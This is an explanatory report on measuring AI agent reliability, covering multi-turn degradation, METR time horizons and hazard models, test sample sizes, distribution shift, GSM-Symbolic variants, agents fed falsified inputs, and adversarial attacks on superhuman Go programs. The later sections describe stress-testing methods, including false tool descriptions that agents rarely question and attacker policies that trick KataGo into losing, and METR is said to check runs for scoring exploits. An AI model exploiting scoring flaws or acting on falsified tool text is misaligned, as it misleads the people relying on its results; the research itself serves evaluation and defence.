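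In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models, the newest of them from May. The Princeton team had already updated the study once, adding models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and said that the trend had held. The team found these two no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. However, the tracker gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability score of 0.79 on GAIA, against 0.72 for GPT-5.2. Most of that gain came from the fault test, in which GPT-5.2 had lost 38 per cent of its accuracy, an unusually large drop. Consistency and the Brier score each rose by only 0.02.

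### Conversations that reveal the task gradually

Whether more capable models are more reliable may also depend on how people give them the task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks both with complete instructions in one message and with a simulated user revealing the instructions piece by piece.

One example is a word problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. When the user gives the details gradually, the melting comes last. A model that answers too early gets three hours instead of the correct five, and it may keep relying on that first attempt after the user mentions the melting.

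The researchers used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times per model in each setting, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell by 39 per cent when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording wasn't the cause of the drop.

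Laban and colleagues then split the fall into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its result on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability more than doubled, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

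Models with higher aptitude were also more reliable when they received complete instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable when the instructions came gradually over a conversation. The two reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, got lost in much the same way as the others. They also wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

The split between aptitude and unreliability depends partly on how the two are defined. Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers, which score 100 and 0. If a model solves such a task in two runs out of ten, its aptitude, the 90th-percentile score, is still 100. Its success rate could therefore fall from 100 to 20 per cent with no loss of aptitude, and the whole decline would count as unreliability. The finding that the models could still do most of the tasks on a good run is sound, but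 good runs can be as rare as one in five.

Setting the models to choose their words with as little randomness as possible cut unreliability by 50 to 80 per cent when the user gave complete instructions at once. When the user gave the instructions gradually over a conversation, it made no difference for GPT-4o mini and reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by only 15 to 20 per cent. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for complete instructions.

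The simulated users were unusual in giving only one detail at a time, but splitting an instruction over just two messages also caused the problem in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A more serious limitation is that all 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. τ-bench also consists of conversations, and GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19 of its 26 tasks on every run, so newer models can be dependable in at least some conversations. For the models that Laban and colleagues tested, the only effective remedy was to put all the information in one message, which a programmer can learn to do but an airline can't expect of its customers.

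## How success falls with task length, and what it takes to show 99 per cent

Agents also fail more often as tasks get longer, even when the instructions are complete from the start. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. It suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them. The relationship between length and success is regular enough to be useful for forecasting, but much too loose for a company to calculate, from a model's results on long tasks, the length at which it would be right 99 per cent of the time.

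### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

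Next, METR fits a curve to the results. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls with length. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. For 80 per cent, (*t*/*h*)^*β* has to equal one quarter, so if *β* is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. A smaller *β* means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two.

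The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the results on short and long tasks separately. According to the January note for METR, a model that improves only on very long tasks can even end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task would take a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, not the time the model spends working. Someone who knew the project well might need much less. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

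Task length predicts success less well outside METR's tasks. The January note reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and the note's author doesn't know why there was no correlation.

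### The 50 and 80 per cent horizons since 2025

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Both horizons had been doubling about every seven months (212 and 213 days). Later that year, a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

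| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

These figures are less exact than they look. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. The growth rate also depends on the starting date. On the new tasks, the horizon's doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

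METR updated the measure again in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are far longer than the old ones and more open-ended, and that models did worse where the work called for judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these results are estimates, because METR hasn't timed people on the tasks.

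Errors in the human times may matter less for the trend than for any single figure. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with realistic errors in those times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were all off in the same direction.

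The 80 per cent horizon in late 2026 is harder to state. One extrapolation, which extends METR's data to newer models through an index of many benchmarks, gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the comparison, the 80 per cent horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

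Naam compares two very different kinds of task, so the gap isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But nine or 16 minutes is probably the more relevant figure for a company buying an agent to do real work. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, which affect the result more at 80 per cent than at 50.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's 2025 results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard. If it is constant, success decays with length just as a radioactive element decays with time, and the 50 per cent horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t*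 is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent that has a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat that to complete two days' work.

To find the horizon for any success rate *p*, set the formula equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

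For 80 per cent this gives 0.32*h*, or about a third of the half-life, which is fairly close to the quarter METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 90 per cent horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, the 99 per cent horizon a seventieth, and the 99.9 per cent horizon a seven-hundredth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

The model also provides a mechanism for the claim that every nine takes the same amount of work, which neither Karpathy nor the Princeton researchers offered. Each nine requires a tenfold longer horizon, or 3.3 doublings, so if horizons double at a steady rate, each nine takes the same *time*. At the 2025 rate that was 23 months, which happens to fall within the 20 to 30 months per nine implied by Karpathy's memory of Tesla. At 3.6 months per doubling, each nine would take about a year, and the best agents' success rate on a task they now complete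 half the time would reach 99 per cent in about 22 months and 99.9 per cent in about 34.

This is a more hopeful forecast than most critics of AI reliability would make. It depends on the hazard staying constant down to the shortest tasks, and Ord had little evidence for that. He fitted his curve to METR's charts by eye, found that it matched about as well as METR's own, and preferred it because it was simpler. He called the results "merely suggestive".

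### The constant hazard gives way

Ord had already noticed in 2025 that human results didn't fit his constant-hazard model. METR's human experts completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they should have completed about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Perhaps people are better at catching their own earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human data may mix strong and weak participants, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

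Later analyses found a milder version of the same pattern in AI agents. Hamilton, whose 2026 analysis Zhao cites, fitted a curve that lets the hazard rise or fall:

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the scale, and *κ* is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a declining one. The estimates of *κ* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up his hypothesis, writing in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

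A declining hazard helps on long tasks, because an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. But if two agents have the same 50 per cent horizon, the one with the declining hazard fails more often in the first few minutes, so it is less reliable on short tasks. The table compares Ord's constant hazard, METR's curve with *β* at 1, and a declining hazard with *κ* at 0.7, for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, about a working week.

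| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Declining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 13 seconds |

At 80 per cent reliability, the three curves are so close that noisy data could hardly separate them. At 99 per cent the longest horizon is six times the shortest, and at 99.9 per cent it is more than 16 times. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by about 27 if the hazard declines, compared with ten if it is constant. Regaining the original horizon after each such step would therefore take 17 months at the current pace of progress, rather than 12.

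Difficulty for AI may not rise smoothly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the 99 per cent horizons in the table are in or near the two-to-30-minute range, so an agent that fails 3 per cent of half-hour tasks may fail almost as often on five-minute ones.

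### Where in a task agents fail

Zhao shows that a declining hazard curve can't show that an agent becomes steadier once it has survived the early steps of a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task, yet the agent completes 55 per cent of two-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour ones. A constant hazard fitted to the two-hour result would predict only 9 per cent at eight hours. The agent does better than that because nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are easy ones, not because it becomes steadier during a task.

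Zhao proves a general version of this. Whenever the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls during each task, one that stays constant and one that rises. METR's published figures for GPT-5 meet the condition, since 25 minutes is less than a fifth of 137. (The margin is thin. Zhao's own fit to METR's runs puts GPT-5 on the other side of it, where only a rising hazard would fit.)

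Repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. If the hazard is constant, succeeding at a task four times out of four is as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The 50 per cent horizon for four straight successes should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's current data, but for none of the ten when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people.

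All such estimates also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a small scale with chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a complete 24-step problem, so if the assumption holds, the success rate at step 24 should be the same in both.

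Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made more mistakes in the first 24 steps of a problem when more steps followed. It worked through 100 problems eight times at each length, and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. It did worse on those steps in the longer version of 65 problems and better in the longer version of 17. In a repeat of the experiment with new problems and different settings, most of the drop in accuracy came just before the halfway point of the longer problems. Among runs with no earlier mistake, the model went wrong on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8 per cent of cases when those were the last steps, and in 13.4 per cent when 24 more followed.

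Qwen3-8B seems to have done worse mainly because the lists in the prompt were longer, even though they added only 144 tokens (the short fragments of text that a model reads). Asking for more answers made little difference when the lists stayed the same length. Zhao tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps. It lost 31.5 percentage points on the shared steps, and longer lists explained about half of that.

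The hazard rose within the 48-step problems. If it had been constant, at least half of the first experiment's runs would have stayed correct to the end, but fewer than a quarter did. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh problem, its error rate fell to about that of an ordinary 24-step problem. Splitting a long job into short ones might therefore make agents more dependable, provided someone can confirm each intermediate result before passing it on.

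Zhao's result comes from two small models doing arithmetic without tools. That is very different from an agent debugging software for a week, and Zhao doesn't claim that the result carries over. But it does undermine the inference from METR's curve to a cause. Agents may fail long tasks because small errors accumulate, or because a long task is harder from the start. A developer would want to know which, since accumulated errors call for better checking along the way, while the other problem might need only a shorter prompt. To separate the two, METR would need to use tasks that share a beginning and record whether each run was still on track at fixed points.

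### How many trials show 99 per cent

Testers have to measure a 99 per cent horizon directly if they cannot extrapolate it. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.99^*n* of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. That probability drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester therefore needs about 300 consecutive trials without a failure. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, requires about ten times as many trials.

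| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | about 470 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For an agent to be likely to pass, it has to be much better than the standard, or the test has to include many more trials and allow some failures.

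Self-driving cars are the classic example of how much testing it takes to show high reliability. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could never settle the question before the cars went on sale. Aircraft regulators ask for evidence about design as well as flying hours for the same reason.

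Software agents are easier to test than cars, because a company can run thousands of trials at once and nobody dies if one fails. But the trials have to be varied, or they could miss the kind of task the agent fails at in use. According to METR's January note, showing a 99 per cent horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in *each* band of task length. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks in total, and only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. If an agent completed all 31, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it succeeds on more than 91 per cent of such tasks.

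Running each of 31 tasks six times gives less evidence than 186 independent trials would, because repeat runs usually have the same result as the first. Zhao cites a finding that a model's runs of a METR task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent.

New tasks are expensive. To time one expert on each of 299 week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about 12,000 hours of work, or six years of one person working full-time, even if every expert succeeded.

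Mistakes in the tasks are a worse problem, because running more trials doesn't fix them. If 2 per cent of tasks have a wrong answer key or can't be done, a perfect agent scores 98 per cent. According to the January note, METR would then have to report a 99 per cent horizon of zero for every model. The measurement is meaningful only if far fewer than 1 per cent of tasks are faulty, whereas nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks were.

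The same effect can distort an 80 per cent horizon. Suppose 15 per cent of the requests that staff give an agent are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, the agent has to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones. Under Ord's constant hazard, this makes its 80 per cent horizon 3.7 times shorter, while its 50 per cent horizon shrinks by less than a quarter. It has no 90 per cent horizon at all. Impossible requests could therefore explain some of Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work, though a factor of 33 or 41 would need more than this. (They wouldn't make the gap irrelevant to a customer, who would still like the agent to say that the request is impossible.)

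A product with one narrow job is much easier to test than a general agent. An invoice processor that handles 1,000 invoices a day produces 2,995 trials within three days, all on the same kind of invoice it will process next week. Checking which ones it got right is the expensive part. If a clerk already checks every invoice, the company gets that information at no extra cost and could use it to decide when to stop checking. However, the count applies only to the version the clerk checked. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old trials are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

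### Human reliability as the standard

An alternative to a fixed threshold is the human-relative horizon, the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human experts. It is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the same kind of curve fitted to the experts' results. On METR's 2025 data, GPT-5 was more reliable than the experts on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50 per cent horizon. Human-relative horizons were doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every seven months for 50 per cent horizons over the same period.

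The idea is appealing, because an employer choosing between a person and an agent cares about exactly this comparison. Unfortunately the crossing point is extremely unstable. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds of success is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of task length. Write the model's line as *a* − *β* ln *t* and the experts' line as *A* − *B* ln *t*. They cross where

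ln *t* = (*a* − *A*) / (*β* − *B*)

As the model's slope approaches the experts', the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. If better motivated experts could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same calculation would give 36 minutes.

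The researcher who proposed the measure didn't take the larger figure literally, and called for better human data. METR's experts are a weak baseline, since their failures often had little to do with how hard a task was. If their curve continued, people would succeed at only 3 per cent of month-long tasks, which is hard to believe of professionals. ErnestScribbler found that the ordinary horizons would be 28 to 47 per cent longer if METR took failed human attempts into account when estimating task lengths.

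The November tasks make it harder to compare GPT-6 Astra's success rate with people's. For most of the week-long tasks that the model can now sometimes do, METR has only an estimate of how long a person would take, and no record of how often people fail.

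## Whether resistance to changed and hostile inputs grows with capability

A success rate applies to the kind of input used in testing, and a product's users will supply other kinds. More capable systems usually handle accidental changes in input better, largely because they make fewer mistakes of every sort. However, greater capability does not guarantee resistance to deliberate attack. Programs that play Go better than any human have lost most of their games against opponents that an amateur can beat.

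### Corrupted and re-collected test sets

Much of the early research on distribution shift used image classifiers, systems that name the object in a photograph. Researchers tested them on corrupted test sets, made by adding noise, blur, fog or compression to the original pictures, and on re-collected test sets, made of new pictures gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNetV2, for example, is a re-collected version of the test set for ImageNet, a standard benchmark. People do about equally well on the original and new pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the results of 78 standard classifiers, all of which did worse on the new pictures.

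Corrupted pictures are easier to produce than new ones, but they are a poor substitute. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions and found that resistance to artificial changes predicted performance under natural changes weakly at best. For example, a classifier that can identify objects through digitally added fog may still fail to recognise a chair in an unusual room.

Ordinary accuracy was a much better guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ordinary and shifted accuracy in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected version. The results lay almost exactly on a line, for old statistical methods as well as neural networks, and longer training moved a model along the line rather than off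 it. (The line is straight only on a scale that stretches the top end, where going from 98 to 99 per cent counts for much more than going from 50 to 51.)

For most of the shifts in the study, developers who raised ordinary accuracy also raised accuracy on shifted data without working on it separately. One exception was a test of detecting tumours in tissue slides, which hospitals stain and scan differently. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent on slides from a new one. The new hospital could not have used ordinary accuracy to tell which of these models worked on its own slides.

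### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, a higher score on shifted data may show only that a model is better in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

*ρ* = *a*₂ − *β*(*a*₁)

where *a*₁ is the model's ordinary accuracy, *a*₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and *β*(*a*₁) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with that ordinary accuracy.

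The accuracy figures in this example are theirs, and the predictions are invented to complete it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 75% | 76% |
| Prediction from the line | 68% | 83% |
| Effective robustness | +7 points | −7 points |

Model B still scores slightly higher on the shifted data, so a customer who cared only about that data should choose it. But Model A's developer may have found a method worth copying, because something other than general accuracy is keeping Model A's score on that data up.

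For agents, the Princeton researchers divide accuracy under disturbance by ordinary accuracy. This ratio rises with capability even when effective robustness stays the same. A model exactly on the line in this example would have a ratio of 0.85 at 80 per cent accuracy and 0.92 at 90 per cent, although its effective robustness would be zero in both cases.

Higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem. If the line continued in the same way, a model with 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary data would score about 98 per cent on shifted data. That drop of about one percentage point would nearly double the number of failures.

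Few of the methods in the 2020 study produced any effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on much larger and more varied image collections sometimes did, by one or two percentage points for the best models on re-collected data, but one classifier trained on 300 million images gained none. A method can also produce effective robustness and still make a product worse. Classifiers trained to resist attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness in a test with neighbouring video frames, but among models of one common design, this training lowered ordinary accuracy so much that accuracy on those frames fell by 8.5 points on average.

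### What became of the GSM-Symbolic result

A similar question arises for language models when the details of a familiar problem change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They reasoned that a pupil who understood the method would do equally well on all the versions. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new ones. In a harder test, the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

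| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps they saw in training. Part of their argument rests on models doing worse when names and numbers change, but the table shows that GPT-4o's score barely fell when they did.

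Later studies have weakened that part of the evidence. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the effect in about half of those eight. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, rebuilt the test in 15 languages and found an average loss of 3.1 points among open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The loss was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 in English, where the margin of error included zero. The size of the loss was unrelated to a model's accuracy, so greater capability didn't remove it in these models.

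More recent commercial models do well on the original variants. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report losses of 2.2 points for OpenAI's o3, 1.3 for GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, and 0.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they also rewrote the stories, for example by turning a plague into a rumour, the three models lost 6.7 to 8.7 points. Some of this larger loss probably comes from how they selected the questions. They discarded many rewrites on which three older models agreed, as potentially too easy, so the remaining questions would have been harder than average even if rewriting a story had no effect.

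Irrelevant clauses are a more persistent problem. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Some of the other questions were less fair. One asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might well leave out the donated ones.

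*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt this test with a control, a neutral clause of the same length containing the same number. The misleading clause lowered accuracy by roughly ten points, about twice as much as the neutral one when the model could reason step by step, so the clause's meaning matters, not just its length. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant facts to school problems in Bangla lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 per cent. In *DAGGER* (2026), another test in Bangla, models that reason at length before answering lost 14 to 20 points, compared with up to 41 for standard models, but used about five times as much text per problem.

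The weakness persisted well after changed names and numbers had stopped causing much trouble. The leading models of late 2026 may or may not still have it, since the models tested are small or date from 2025.

### Agents that receive wrong or missing information

Agents rely on other inputs besides the user's request, and an outdated policy document can lead one to approve a refund that the current rules forbid. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten current models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work from banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in ordinary software. For each task, they removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Every altered task could still be solved, though the agent sometimes had to ask for a missing fact.

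All ten models did worse, by an average of 22 per cent of their score on APEX-Agents and 26 per cent on Toolathlon. Four of them show how much the losses varied:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
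| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

Xu and colleagues compared each model's proportional loss with its score on a general capability index. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could miss a real relationship. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others.

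The same data give a quite different picture when used to test, as in the image studies, whether the original scores predict the altered ones. On Toolathlon the correlation is 0.97, so the original score accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation between models. On APEX-Agents the correlation is 0.71, and the original score accounts for only half. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on that benchmark but came seventh on the altered tasks. Twenty-five tasks are too few to rank models that score within a few points of each other, but a fall from 88 to 47 is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

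Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. The model rarely questioned the altered information. In a related analysis, giving a tool a false description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message.

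### Robust accuracy and certified guarantees

Accidental changes are at least not chosen to do harm. To measure resistance to changes that are, researchers first set a limit on what an attacker may do. With pictures, they might allow a change of up to 2 steps in each pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for most people to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier gets right under every change within the limit. A picture *x* with the correct label *y* counts only if

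*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with max |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

where *f* is the classifier, *δ* is the change and *ε* is the limit.

Nobody can try every allowed change, so testers use a program that searches for a harmful one. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right, and the program finds harmful changes for 300 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 60 per cent. It could be much lower, because a better search might find harmful changes for more of the remaining 600.

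In a robustness test, the attacker has to know about the defence. Otherwise, a developer could change the classifier so that one search program fails, and the measured robust accuracy might rise to 85 per cent even though all the harmful input changes would still work. An attacker who knew what the developer had done could adjust the search and find them again.

A certified guarantee gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer for a given picture. If the developer can prove this for 450 of the 1,000 pictures, robust accuracy is at least 45 per cent, whatever attacks anyone invents later. The true figure is between 45 and 60 per cent. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the limit, such as a sticker that a real attacker could put on the object.

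### Go programs that lose to weak players

Robustness should be relatively easy to achieve in Go because the best programs are far stronger than any human, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and training through self-play constantly tests a program for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually difficult to defeat.

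Researchers trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, with the attacker learning only from its own side of the games. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. These wins were close to a technicality, and a simple ban on early passing stopped the attack completely.

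Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it.

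KataGo can also spend more time looking ahead, which is roughly its equivalent of extra reasoning. This helped, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo explores per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already stronger than the best humans) | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million (over an hour per move on a powerful home computer) | 72% |

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

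KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47 per cent of games against an improved KataGo that explored 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program:

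| Defence | Result against earlier attackers | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost up to 90% of games |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker | Lost 78% of games |

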